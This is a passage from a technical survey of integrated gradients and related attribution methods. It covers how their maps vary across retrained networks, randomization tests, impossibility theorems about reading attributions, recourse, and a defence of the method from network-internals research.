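IG had a higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) than the gradient in every column, by 18% to 71%, but its noise was still 1.3 to 1.7 times its signal. These ratios can be converted into a similarity between the maps from two copies. If each map is μ plus an independent deviation, the average dot product of two maps is ‖μ‖² and the average squared length of one is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². Their cosine similarity is therefore about SNR²/(1 + SNR²), or 0.25 to 0.36 for IG and 0.16 to 0.26 for the gradient. IG maps of ImageNet photographs kept a similarity of about 0.57 under the small input noise that Yeh and colleagues used. The networks and images differ, but retraining seems to change IG maps more than slight input noise does.

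Even pure noise would give a ratio of 0.18, because the average of 30 noise maps still has a length of ‖σ‖/√30. SHAP's lowest ratio is not far above this, while IG's ratios are well above it.

SmoothGrad, which here averages IG maps over noisy versions of the image, made the maps slightly more consistent across retrained copies on CIFAR-10 but did not help on ImageNette. It smooths one network's behaviour around one image, and most of the difference between retrained copies does not come from that local behaviour. Kinks in the network do not seem to be the main cause either. The VGG19 copies on ImageNette used softplus, a smooth replacement for ReLU, and their maps varied about as much as those of the other networks.

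Woerl and colleagues used plain gradients to look for causes of the differences between copies. Giving every ResNet18 copy the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the order of the training images matters too. They also trained 20 copies of each of many small networks on Fashion-MNIST. Gradients were steadier in networks with wider layers and less steady in those with more layers. Adding ReLU units or max-pooling lowered the ratio most.

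The paper also shows pairs of maps that highlight almost entirely different parts of an image, but these pairs were hand-picked for their variability. Based on viewing many maps in sequence, the paper concludes that part of the variation comes from copies concentrating on different features of the same object, and that the rest looks like background noise.

### Other comparisons, from X-rays to text

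Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a much stricter test. For each pair of networks, they trained a linear classifier to tell which of the two networks a map came from. If M is the classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the maps is 1 − 2·|M − 0.5|, averaged over pairs. It is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right.

The consistency of integrated gradients (IG) was 0 on MNIST, whether the networks differed in seed, data order or dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). For a DenseNet-121 that detects fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, IG's consistency across seeds was 0.20, which means that a classifier trained to tell the networks' attributions apart was right about 90% of the time. SHAP scored 0.33 on the same task.

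Two networks' maps can be nearly identical and still have a consistency of 0, because the score measures whether a classifier can detect a difference, however small. If one network's maps matched the other's except for a faint dot in one corner, the classifier could separate them perfectly. Because of completeness, a network with generally higher class scores also has IG maps with higher sums. A linear classifier can use that difference even if the patterns match, unless the maps are rescaled first. Watson and colleagues chose the measure to detect small changes, and it does, but it doesn't show whether a doctor would draw different conclusions from two maps.

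*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw et al., 2020) compared maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks on chest X-rays, using structural similarity, an image-comparison score that equals 1 for identical maps. IG scored below 0.5 for both collapsed lungs and pneumonia. XRAI was the most repeatable method, scoring 0.64 for collapsed lungs and 0.84 for pneumonia. It sums IG attributions over regions of the image, which apparently removes much of the variation. But some of that agreement is automatic, because the regions are computed from the image and are therefore the same for both networks.

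IG can be much steadier across retrained networks when the inputs are not images. For networks trained on gene data involving the immune signal interferon beta, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the spread of each gene's percentile rank across seeds. Unrelated rankings would have a spread of 0.278. With one map of gene interactions, the typical spread was 0.09 to 0.11 for IG and 0.12 to 0.16 for DeepSHAP, so a gene in the middle of the IG ranking would typically move by about ten percentile points. One likely reason for the contrast with images is that a gene is the same variable in every example, while neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable and a network can use any of them.

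How much the top-ranked features of retrained networks overlap also depends on the source of randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. They compared pairs of networks with nearly the best accuracy, using only inputs where both predicted the same class. Across four methods including IG, changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap on tabular data. The differences between sources were smaller on images.

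The evidence for language models comes from attribution methods other than integrated gradients. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, found that 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds in small text classifiers, with importance measured mainly by attention weights. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a transformer for each task and used layer-wise relevance propagation. When the label depended on whether a ten-word sentence contained "John" or "James", the copies' relevance maps agreed almost perfectly. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the typical correlation between one copy's map and the average of the rest fell to around 0.7, although the task remained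 perfectly learnable. No single word in those sentences indicated the class, so there was no common word on which the copies' relevance scores could concentrate.

Vision transformers also vary between training runs. In one setting in *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), training on the same data with three different seeds produced networks with three kinds of internal pattern, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. Neither that study nor the language studies measured IG, so how much IG varies across retrained transformers remains an open question.

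### Identical labels with unrelated gradients

Networks with similar accuracy can have very different gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved an extreme case of this. For any classifier H that outputs 1 or −1, and any unrelated function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as H. Its underlying score has the same gradient as g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along H's decision boundary.

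The construction shifts g up or down:

1. Where H outputs 1, use g − inf g + c, with c a small positive constant and inf g the greatest lower bound of g. This is always positive.
2. Where H outputs −1, use g − sup g − c, with sup g the least upper bound. This is always negative.
3. Within a distance of ε/2 from the boundary, multiply the result by 2d/ε, where d is the distance to the boundary. The score then passes continuously through zero.

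Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so outside the strip the new score has exactly the gradient of g, and its sign always matches H.

Suppose H depends only on the sign of x₁, with g = sin(x₂) and c = 0.1. The new score is sin(x₂) + 1.1 where x₁ is positive and sin(x₂) − 1.1 where it is negative. At (1, 1), the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 0.54 for x₂. A gradient map would therefore highlight only x₂, which has no effect on the label.

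Whether IG has the same error depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (−1, 0), the path crosses the boundary, where the score jumps by 2.2. Completeness requires the attributions to account for that jump, and IG assigns it to x₁. For a very thin strip, IG assigns about 2.2 to x₁ and 0.84 to x₂. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the path stays on the positive side, and IG assigns 0 to x₁ and 0.84 to x₂. The theorem therefore only partly carries over to IG, mainly for paths that stay on one side of the boundary.

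Black and colleagues also used plain gradients rather than IG. They trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets and compared the five highest-ranked features for the same record. On German Credit, which predicts credit risk, two networks with different seeds shared 27% of their top five features on average, or 1.35 features. This is the source of the often-repeated result that such networks share fewer than two of their top five features. Networks that differed by a single training example shared 49%, or about 2.5 features.

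Even within one network, two different applicants' maps shared 20% of their top five features. So on this dataset, knowing that two maps were for the same applicant barely helped predict whether they would agree. But German Credit is small, with 1,000 records, and on 57% of the test cases at least two networks predicted different labels. On Adult, a census dataset with about 30,000 records, maps for the same person from networks with different seeds shared 83% of their top five features, compared with 46% for maps of different people from one network.

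### Whether differing maps show a fault in the method

Unless it comes from numerical error, the variation in these results reflects differences between the retrained networks, so it does not show that IG is unreliable. IG has no randomness of its own, and by implementation invariance it gives the same attributions for networks that compute the same function. Two copies with different maps for the same input and baseline must therefore compute different functions.

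Watson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from measurements. They found that scores on common tests of how faithful a map is to its network correlated only weakly with consistency across retrained copies, and they attributed the inconsistency to the trained networks. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) separated the variation caused by retraining from the variation caused by the explanation method, using a method that, unlike integrated gradients, involves randomness. Importance scores varied widely across five networks trained with different seeds, but much less across five runs of the method on one network.

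This defence is incomplete because implementation invariance does not establish how much the functions differ. Suppose one copy computes f and another computes f + 0.01·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)), the ripple from the section on input noise. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but by linearity their IG scores at (1, 1) differ by 10 for x₁ and −10 for x₂. Both maps are correct, but it would be wrong to tell a user that the networks work differently in any way that matters. Apicella and colleagues likewise warn that low overlap between maps is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms. A better check is to change the disputed feature and see whether one network's output changes more than the other's.

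Variation between retrained copies also does harm when someone reads an attribution map as a fact about the data, which is the use Woerl and colleagues had in mind. For example, a researcher might train a network to predict from tissue images how a tumour will respond to treatment, then use attributions to learn which features of the tissue matter. The network's random seed has no bearing on the disease, so if a copy trained with another seed highlights a different structure, the first map was at best an incomplete account of the tissue, even if it described the first network faithfully.

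Suppose a bank retrains its network every month and rejects the same loan applicant twice, giving income as the main reason the first month and length of employment the second. Each explanation may be right about its own network, but the applicant has no stable advice to act on. An audit has the same limitation, because an attribution map from one copy of the network is not evidence about the copy that replaces it.

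### Averaging over copies

Woerl and colleagues propose averaging the maps of many independently trained copies to answer questions about the data. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of copies, so 30 copies raise the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold. IG's ratios of 0.58 to 0.74 would become roughly 3.2 to 4.1. By the conversion used earlier, the average maps of two separate groups of 30 copies would have a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

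Because IG is linear, averaging the maps of the retrained copies gives the IG map of the ensemble that outputs their average score. Anyone who deploys that ensemble gets a map that is steadier than a single copy's and faithful to the model in use. Guided IG and IDGI are not linear, so the average of their maps is not guaranteed to match the ensemble's map.

The average attribution across copies does not describe any single copy. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and half the copies compute x₁ while the other half compute x₂. At (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes each copy's output entirely to the feature it uses, so the average assigns half to each feature. The average correctly shows that both features predict the label, but no copy uses both. Averaging also does not remove influences that all copies share, such as their design or training settings.

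Black and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 20 networks. Averaging roughly doubled the agreement between gradient maps on their main measures, and agreement kept rising with the number of networks. They also had each ensemble return a label only if its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant. Ensembles of five networks never returned a label, because even a unanimous vote has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring when two labels are equally likely, which is above the 5% limit. With ten networks, no two ensembles gave conflicting labels on any test case. They returned no label on 3–6% of cases for most datasets, but on 29% for German Credit. Excluding those cases also made the remaining maps more consistent, mostly on German Credit.

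Training ten or thirty networks takes a lot of compute. Madhyastha and Jain instead averaged the weights at every step of a single training run and restarted each pass through the data from the average. This reduced the spread in accuracy between seeds by 72% on average. If the question concerns a whole dataset, one can also pool maps over many images. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) ranked image regions by their typical Grad-CAM score over a test set and found that correlations between such rankings were stable across seeds.

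### Networks with random weights

Other critics worried that IG maps depend too little on a network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look different from the originals. On MNIST, however, the rank correlation between the original and new IG maps stayed close to 1, and the new maps still looked like the digits.

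Sundararajan and Taly traced this result to two choices in the analysis. One was to include the black pixels, whose shared scores of zero inflate a rank correlation. If a fraction z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the correlation is

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

Two unrelated maps would score 0.86 when half the pixels are zero, and 0.98 at the 80% typical of MNIST, so they would have produced almost the reported value.

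The other choice was to take absolute values, which treats evidence for a digit the same as evidence against it. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0 as the layers were randomized. With absolute values and the black pixels excluded, it dropped as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly explained the remaining correlation by noting that IG multiplies gradients by the change in each pixel, which tends to give bright pixels large scores even when the gradients are random. Pairs of maps made by multiplying the same digit by different random numbers had an average correlation of 0.42.

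The reply covers one method on one dataset and does not claim to show that IG is trustworthy. It does establish that IG's signed scores depend on the network's weights. The pictures people look at are less reassuring, since they often show absolute values and can display the outline of a digit whatever the network has learned. Rescaling each picture to full brightness also hides the sum of the scores, which shrank towards zero as the weights became random.

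Later tests suggest that the concern extends beyond MNIST. Arun and colleagues required that randomising all of a network's weights change a map at least as much as the maps of two different X-rays differ. IG failed this test on the collapsed-lung images, as did XRAI, the most repeatable method in their study. For pneumonia, IG maps from a random network matched the doctors' markings about as well as IG maps from the trained network did. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reran the randomisation test and again found that some methods' maps keep their structure when all the weights are random.

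IG can seem both too sensitive and too insensitive to changes in the network because it multiplies two factors for each pixel. The first, the pixel's change from the baseline, is the same for every network, while the second, the average gradient, differs between copies. Comparisons of absolute values or overall appearance depend strongly on the first factor, and comparisons of signed scores depend more on the second. Comparisons of retrained copies should therefore also include the similarity between maps from untrained networks. On MNIST digits, a correlation of 0.4 between absolute scores would be no higher than the correlation between maps from two random networks.

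## Impossibility proofs about attributions and model behaviour

An attribution map can be stable under noise and consistent across retrained networks and still leave a user's question unanswered. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of reading an IG map is guaranteed to beat guessing about how a model responds to changes near one input. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP. The final version of the paper appeared in PNAS in January 2024. The theorem supports the usual criticism about spurious features, but only for judging how a model responds near one input, which is a narrower task than the word "spurious" suggests.

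### Reading an attribution as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis. Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant, and the user wants to know whether a slightly different income would change the score. One hypothesis is that the score stays the same for all incomes near the applicant's, and the other is that it rises with income. The user chooses between them by applying a rule to the attribution map, such as concluding that the score rises whenever income's attribution is above 0.5. The rule can be as complicated as the user likes and may involve randomness.

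Two rates measure how good the rule is. The true positive rate is the probability that it outputs "it responds" when the model does respond, and the true negative rate is the probability that it outputs "no response" when the model does not. Both rates depend on the model, so Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each over all the models the user considers possible. The user can count on at least these rates without knowing more about the model.

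Someone who ignores the map and answers "it responds" with probability p has a true positive rate of p and a true negative rate of 1 − p, which add up to 1. A perfect rule would reach 2. The theorem states that for any rule based on a complete and linear attribution,

guaranteed true positive rate + guaranteed true negative rate ≤ 1

The proof assumes that the possible models include sums of one-feature functions built from a few straight pieces, which ReLU networks can represent. It also assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, so that two models can differ at the baseline and still behave identically near the input.

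### Three models with the same score

A one-feature example with baseline 0 and input 1 shows why the theorem holds. Model A rises steadily to 1 by x = 0.9, then stays flat. Model B rises to 0.5 by x = 0.9, then climbs with slope 5. Model C rises to 1.5 by x = 0.9, then falls with slope −5.

| Model | Output at 0 | at 0.9 | at 0.95 | at 1 | at 1.05 | IG at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
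| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the IG score at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for A, B and C. But near the input, changing the feature does not change A's output, while it changes B's strongly and C's just as strongly in the opposite direction.

Any rule for telling A from B receives the same score for both, so it returns "it responds" with the same probability q. Its true positive rate on B is q and its true negative rate on A is 1 − q. The guaranteed rates can be no higher than these, so their sum is at most 1. Giving the user the model's output at the input or at the baseline would not help, because A and B have the same outputs at both points.

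Each model is a simple weighted sum of two ReLU units, one that switches on at 0 and one at 0.9. IG has made no error, since the output did rise by 1 between baseline and input.

Some variants of IG, including Guided IG and IDGI, lack linearity, so the theorem doesn't formally cover them. But both still have the same problem in a one-feature model, where completeness alone determines the score and they give 1 to all three models.

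### The general construction

The same trick works for any local behaviour and any score. Choose how the output should depend on feature j within a distance δ of its actual value xⱼ, and call this piece g. Extend g beyond the neighbourhood by holding it at its edge values. Let e(t) be the distance from t to the neighbourhood, which is zero inside it. Then define

fⱼ(t) = g(t) + c·e(t)

Changing the constant c tilts the function outside the neighbourhood and leaves it alone inside. Bilodeau and colleagues allow the baseline to be a whole distribution of reference inputs, in which case completeness refers to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. If b stands for a random baseline value of the feature and E for the average, the score of this one-feature model is

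g(xⱼ) − E[g(b)] − c·E[e(b)]

Some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, so E[e(b)] is positive, and one can pick c to make the score equal any number a:

c = (g(xⱼ) − E[g(b)] − a) / E[e(b)]

For model B, the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1, and the single baseline value is 0, which is 0.9 away from the lower edge. The value of g is 1 at the input and 0.5 at the lower edge. A score of 1 requires c = (1 − 0.5 − 1)/0.9, or about −0.56, so the output falls from 0.5 at the edge to 0 at the baseline.

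With many features, one can build such a function for each and add them up. The attribution method is linear, so the scores stay the same. Any list of scores is therefore compatible with any combination of one-feature behaviours near the input.

The construction depends on the second assumption because, if the whole baseline lay inside the neighbourhood, e(b) would always be zero and c would have no effect on the score. The construction therefore does not apply to questions about changes large enough to reach the baseline.

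### The corollary on spurious features

To apply the theorem to spurious features, Bilodeau and colleagues frame the problem as a test of whether the model's output depends on a given feature near the input. Their printed definition mistakenly bounds the size of the output when the feature changes, instead of the change in the output. Taken literally, the definition would count a model that returns 5 for every input as depending on every feature.

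The slip is harmless because the main theorem also covers the intended reading, in which the test is whether |f(x′) − f(x)| stays below some tolerance ε for all x′ that differ from x only slightly and only in feature j. Suppose one model's output does not change anywhere in this neighbourhood, and another's changes by x′ⱼ − xⱼ. If ε is smaller than the neighbourhood's radius, the first model passes the test and the second fails. For a larger ε, a steeper second model would fail. The construction gives both models the same attributions. Models A and B are one such pair. Within 0.1 of the input, A's output does not change and B's changes by up to 0.5.

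The corollary rules out a guaranteed test for *local* dependence on a feature. Whether a feature is spurious is a separate question, for at least two reasons.

A test of local dependence can fail to detect a spurious feature. Suppose x is the darkness of a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, and a network's disease score follows model A. Fading the watermark by 5% doesn't change the score, so the local test correctly shows no response. But erasing the watermark would lower the score from 1 to 0. A doctor worried about watermarks wants to know the effect of erasing them, which IG's attribution of 1 correctly measures.

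Local dependence can also flag a feature that isn't spurious. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label but help a model cancel noise in other features, like the 12 signal-free features in the artificial data for ROAR. In the model x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is a signal plus a disturbance and x₂ is the disturbance alone, IG gives x₂ a score whenever the disturbance differs from its baseline value. The article criticizes IG and many other methods for this, since a user may take the score to mean that x₂ predicts the label. The score is still a correct description of the model, and a perfect detector of local dependence would also flag x₂, even though x₂ isn't spurious. Analysing the function alone cannot show whether a model should use a feature.

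For the watermark, a better baseline helps more than a better rule for reading the map. If the baseline is the same X-ray with the watermark erased, only the watermark's pixels differ, so by completeness their scores add up to exactly the change in output that erasing it causes. An all-black baseline doesn't guarantee this. In the x₁·x₂ example from the introduction, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, but IG gives x₁ only 3. With the watermark-free baseline, however, the user could get the total without IG by running the network on both images and subtracting. IG adds only how that total is divided among the watermark's pixels, which the doctor probably doesn't need.

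### Where the plain gradient succeeds

Gradient maps, which do not satisfy completeness, succeed on the most local version of the task. The derivative at the input measures how the model responds to a very small change there. It is 0 for model A, 5 for B and −5 for C, so it distinguishes the three. IG fails at the same task for any neighbourhood, however small, that leaves out some of the baseline.

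Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient works in a small enough neighbourhood, but how small depends on the model, and the user can't see it. In the ripple example from the section on input noise, f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x), the slope at x = 1.0022 is about −9. Raising x by 0.01 from there increases the output by 0.016, although a user might conclude from the slope that the output would fall.

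Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) also proved a theorem about this limit in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Their setup assumes that someone knows which class of functions the model belongs to and has seen its prediction at one point. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could still be. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in the set can fit random labels on a sample of points.

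Over all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, the gradient at a point is not informative in this sense. For any draw of labels, one can bend the best-fitting function in a tiny region around the explained point until it has the required gradient. Its values at the sample points don't change, so it fits the labels as well as before. Knowing the gradient therefore excludes many functions without making the remaining set any simpler. Günther and colleagues proved the same for functions that stay within a small margin of a straight line, a case close to the ripple example.

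The proofs use the raw gradient, but the argument extends to IG for a single feature. Someone who knows the output at the input and the IG score can work out only the output at the baseline. One can change the function's shape around the baseline as easily as around the input.

The gradient becomes informative again once the class contains only functions with small gradients and small curvature. Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose such properties along with each explanation, or certify that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Without such an assurance, they consider current explanations of single predictions meaningless for auditing. That judgement is harsher than their theorem requires, since the gradient still describes exactly what an infinitesimal change does, although few auditors ask about that.

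### Worst cases and trained networks

One objection to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is that it concerns a worst case. The guaranteed rates are minimums over every model in the class, including ones that no training run would produce. A rule could be right for 99% of the networks people train and still have guaranteed rates that sum to 1.

The objection is sound, but the failing models need not be strange. Model A is an ordinary saturated function, and GoogLeNet's score flattened in the same way for all thirty photographs that Sundararajan and colleagues tried. Model B is less typical because its steepest part lies at the input. One would look for such behaviour near the decision boundaries of trained networks, where the output changes quickly.

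Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result. In a simple class of polynomials with random coefficients, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time, and random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. So the failure does not depend on an adversary choosing the model. But the calculation assumes a spread-out baseline with a mean of zero, which excludes the single reference input that people normally use with IG.

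That assumption can make a large difference. One example is f(t) = a·t + b·t², with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The slope at t = 1 is a + 2b. With a single baseline of 0, the IG attribution at t = 1 is a + b, which has the opposite sign to the slope about 10% of the time. If the baseline values instead have mean 0 and variance 1, the b terms cancel, the attribution is a, and the signs disagree 35% of the time. Random quadratics are no better a model of trained networks than the worst case is, so neither percentage estimates how often the signs disagree in a real image classifier.

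How much would one have to know about a network to trust the sign of an IG score? If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, the reasoning from the section on input noise gives

|IGᵢ(x)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) − ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖/2

The first term is the average slope on the path and the second is the slope at the input. If the average slope is larger in absolute value than the right-hand side, both slopes must have the same sign, and the theorem's bad cases cannot occur. This could be a useful check for a smooth network with a few features.

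The smoothness bound is close to useless for photographs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If they average around half of full brightness, the image is about 190 from a black baseline, so L, the limit on how fast the gradient can change, would have to be around a hundredth of the average slope or less for the bound to be informative. ReLU networks have no finite L. Assuming smoothness therefore doesn't make IG reliable on images. Experiments are needed to find out how often the bad cases occur, and Bilodeau and colleagues also ran some.

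### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from the theorem that once a user has said exactly what they want to know, they can often find out by running the model on altered inputs. Two extra evaluations, at 0.95 and 1.05, tell A, B and C apart.

When several features may interact, the user has to search a neighbourhood of the input. Suppose each of d features may change by up to δ, which defines a box around the input, and the user wants to distinguish a model that is flat in this box from one whose output changes by at least Δ somewhere in it. The user evaluates the model at n random points in the box and answers "it responds" if any output differs from the original by more than Δ/2. A flat model never produces such a difference, so the true negative rate is 1.

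For a model that does respond, the risk is that every random point misses the place where it does. If the output cannot change too abruptly, all points within some distance r of the peak, measured feature by feature, also clear the threshold. These points form a smaller box, which fills a share (r/δ)^d of the neighbourhood. All n queries miss it with probability (1 − (r/δ)^d)ⁿ, and this is at most α if

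n ≥ ln(1/α) · (δ/r)^d

Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require about 20,000 evaluations. According to the formula, that many evaluations give a 95% chance of detection if r is at least 41% of δ. At the same ratio, eight evaluations are enough for one feature, while twenty features require over 100 million.

The bound also assumes that the peak lies away from the edge of the neighbourhood. If the peak is at a corner, only 1/2^d of the smaller box lies inside the neighbourhood, so with ten features the search could take about a thousand times as long. A linear model with no zero weights always has its largest change at a corner, so this case is not rare, and it is sensible to test some corners deliberately.

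So the method suits questions about a few features, or about a group of pixels that can be changed together, such as a watermark. It can't replace a map of 50,000 separate pixels. IG computes its map from 20 to 300 gradients. The theorem explains part of why this takes so little computation, since the map doesn't contain the answers that the more computationally intensive search is meant to find.

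### Useful advice and steady advice

Loan applicants usually want to know what they could change to get a better decision, which researchers call recourse. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies here because applicants would need opposite advice under models B and C, which have the same score. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved a different limit that holds for all attribution methods, whether or not they are complete.

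They require an attribution to be both useful for recourse and robust. It is useful for recourse if, whenever the applicant can reach a good enough outcome by moving at most a distance δ, it points towards such an outcome. Its length doesn't matter, and if several directions work, it can point in any of them. It is robust if it is continuous, so that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical advice. For any reasonable way of measuring what the applicant gains, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can meet both requirements.

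The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose the applicant wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

1. Moving left by 2 changes the output by 4 − 4x, which is enough if x ≤ 0.75.
2. Moving right by 2 changes it by 4 + 4x, which is enough if x ≥ −0.75.
3. Below −0.75 only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative. Above 0.75 only moving right works, so it must be positive.
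4. A continuous attribution must pass through zero somewhere in between. There it points nowhere, although the applicant could succeed by going either way.

One author met this problem when an automated check kept rejecting his photograph for a Dutch railway card. In the paper's version, the check computes the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the photograph if that difference is too small. When the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero and so is the IG map with a black baseline. The applicant could fix the photograph by darkening or lightening the background, but the map doesn't show either option.

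Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem for IG with f(x) = e^(−x²), a baseline of 0 and an applicant who wants to lower the output. The IG score is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. They read a negative score as advice to decrease x, which is bad advice for someone far to the right of 0. This reading is open to dispute, because a negative score means that moving from the baseline to x lowered the output, and continuing in that direction would lower it further. But at x = 0 the score is zero on any reading, even though moving in either direction would lower the output.

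The paper also describes IG as always continuous. This is true for a continuous model with one feature, because the score is then f(x) − f(x′), but it can fail with two features, as in the |x₁ − x₂| example from the section on input noise. IG can therefore lack robustness on some models without gaining usefulness.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, since advice that doesn't improve the outcome defeats the purpose. An explanation can always provide recourse by pointing to the nearest input with a good enough outcome, but it then jumps wherever two such inputs are equally near. The jumps disappear if the set of accepted inputs is convex, as with a linear classifier, because the nearest accepted input is then unique. They also suggest returning all the directions that work. For x², the explanation would be "left", then "left or right", then "right" as x increases,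 and every applicant would get at least one direction.

A similar conflict arises across retrained networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers equally good models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to the next, so no method can be both faithful and stable and still rank every pair of features. The proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a computer-checked version in Lean. Averaging over many models and accepting ties avoids the conflict, which resembles Woerl and colleagues' proposal to average maps over copies.

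### Completeness and the local slope

Completeness ties IG to its baseline, and other proofs show that it conflicts directly with local requirements. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that no method can satisfy both completeness with a baseline and a local version of the rule that irrelevant features get zero. In Model A, for example, the output does not depend on x near the input, so the local rule requires a score of 0, while completeness requires 1. The paper treats this conflict as a reason to reject the local rule, but a user interested in small changes might reject completeness instead.

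Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved a related result for piecewise linear models, which include all ReLU networks. They require a map to be the same at all points on the same linear piece. A gradient map satisfies this requirement because the slopes are constant on each piece. They proved that, in general, no map can both satisfy this requirement and account for the model's output. A linear model of D features has D slopes and a constant term, which makes D + 1 numbers, while a map has only D numbers.

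Their example has the output x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the IG scores are:

| Input | IG of x₁ | IG of x₂ | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 3 and 1 |

At all three inputs the output is three times as responsive to x₁ as to x₂, but IG ranks x₂ higher at the first, scores the two equally at the second and ranks x₁ higher at the third. The ranking changes because the early part of the path, where x₂ has the steeper slope, makes up a smaller share of the path each time. In the original example the output drops to 0 when only one feature is above 1, which no ReLU network would reproduce exactly. That jump isn't necessary, because the function x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1) is continuous, agrees with the original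 on both pieces and gets the same scores.

Crediting x₂ with 3.5 is a reasonable account of how the output grew from 0 to 6 at (1.5, 1.5), since x₂ had the steeper slope for two thirds of the path. Srinivas and Fleuret call the IG ranking counter-intuitive, but it is so only for someone who expects attributions to reflect local slopes.

"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" avoids its own impossibility theorem by scoring the network's biases as well as its inputs. In a ReLU network, the gradient times the input, summed over features, plus the corresponding sum over biases, equals the output exactly. This satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, completeness and weak dependence, and needs no baseline. But the scores may describe the computation accurately without helping a user who wants to know whether an input mattered. For example, the function min(x, 1) equals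 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and at x = 2 the method gives all the credit to the constant 1 and none to x.

### A defence from research on network internals

Some researchers who apply IG inside networks defend it. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls IG a "decent attribution method" for measuring how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. The goal was to find groups of strongly interacting features, which might be separate modules of the network. This required measuring the strength of each connection but not describing what it does.

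They argue from five properties. Four are those that Sundararajan and colleagues gave for IG, including completeness and implementation invariance. The fifth concerns coordinates. One can describe a layer's activation vector using any set of perpendicular axes. If one axis points along the vector itself, that axis should receive all the attribution, because the vector has no component along the others.

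IG has the fifth property because its path runs straight from zero to the activation vector and never moves along the other axes. A bent path can move along those axes and give them attribution. Apollo Research concludes that IG is the only method with all five properties. The step from the first four properties to path methods repeats the uniqueness claim that Lundstrom and colleagues corrected, so the argument needs their extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no score may be negative if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input.

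The researchers say in the post that they have no principled way to choose a baseline. A layer whose inputs are all zero need not output zero, which is a problem for zero, the baseline that seems natural. The sigmoid function, for example, returns 0.5 when its input is zero. The average activation over the training data has a similar problem, because a layer's average output generally differs from its output at the average input. With either baseline, the attributions in one layer may not add up to the activations that the next step of the analysis starts from. To summarise many examples, the researchers take the root mean square of each score. This keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the resulting scores no longer satisfy completeness.

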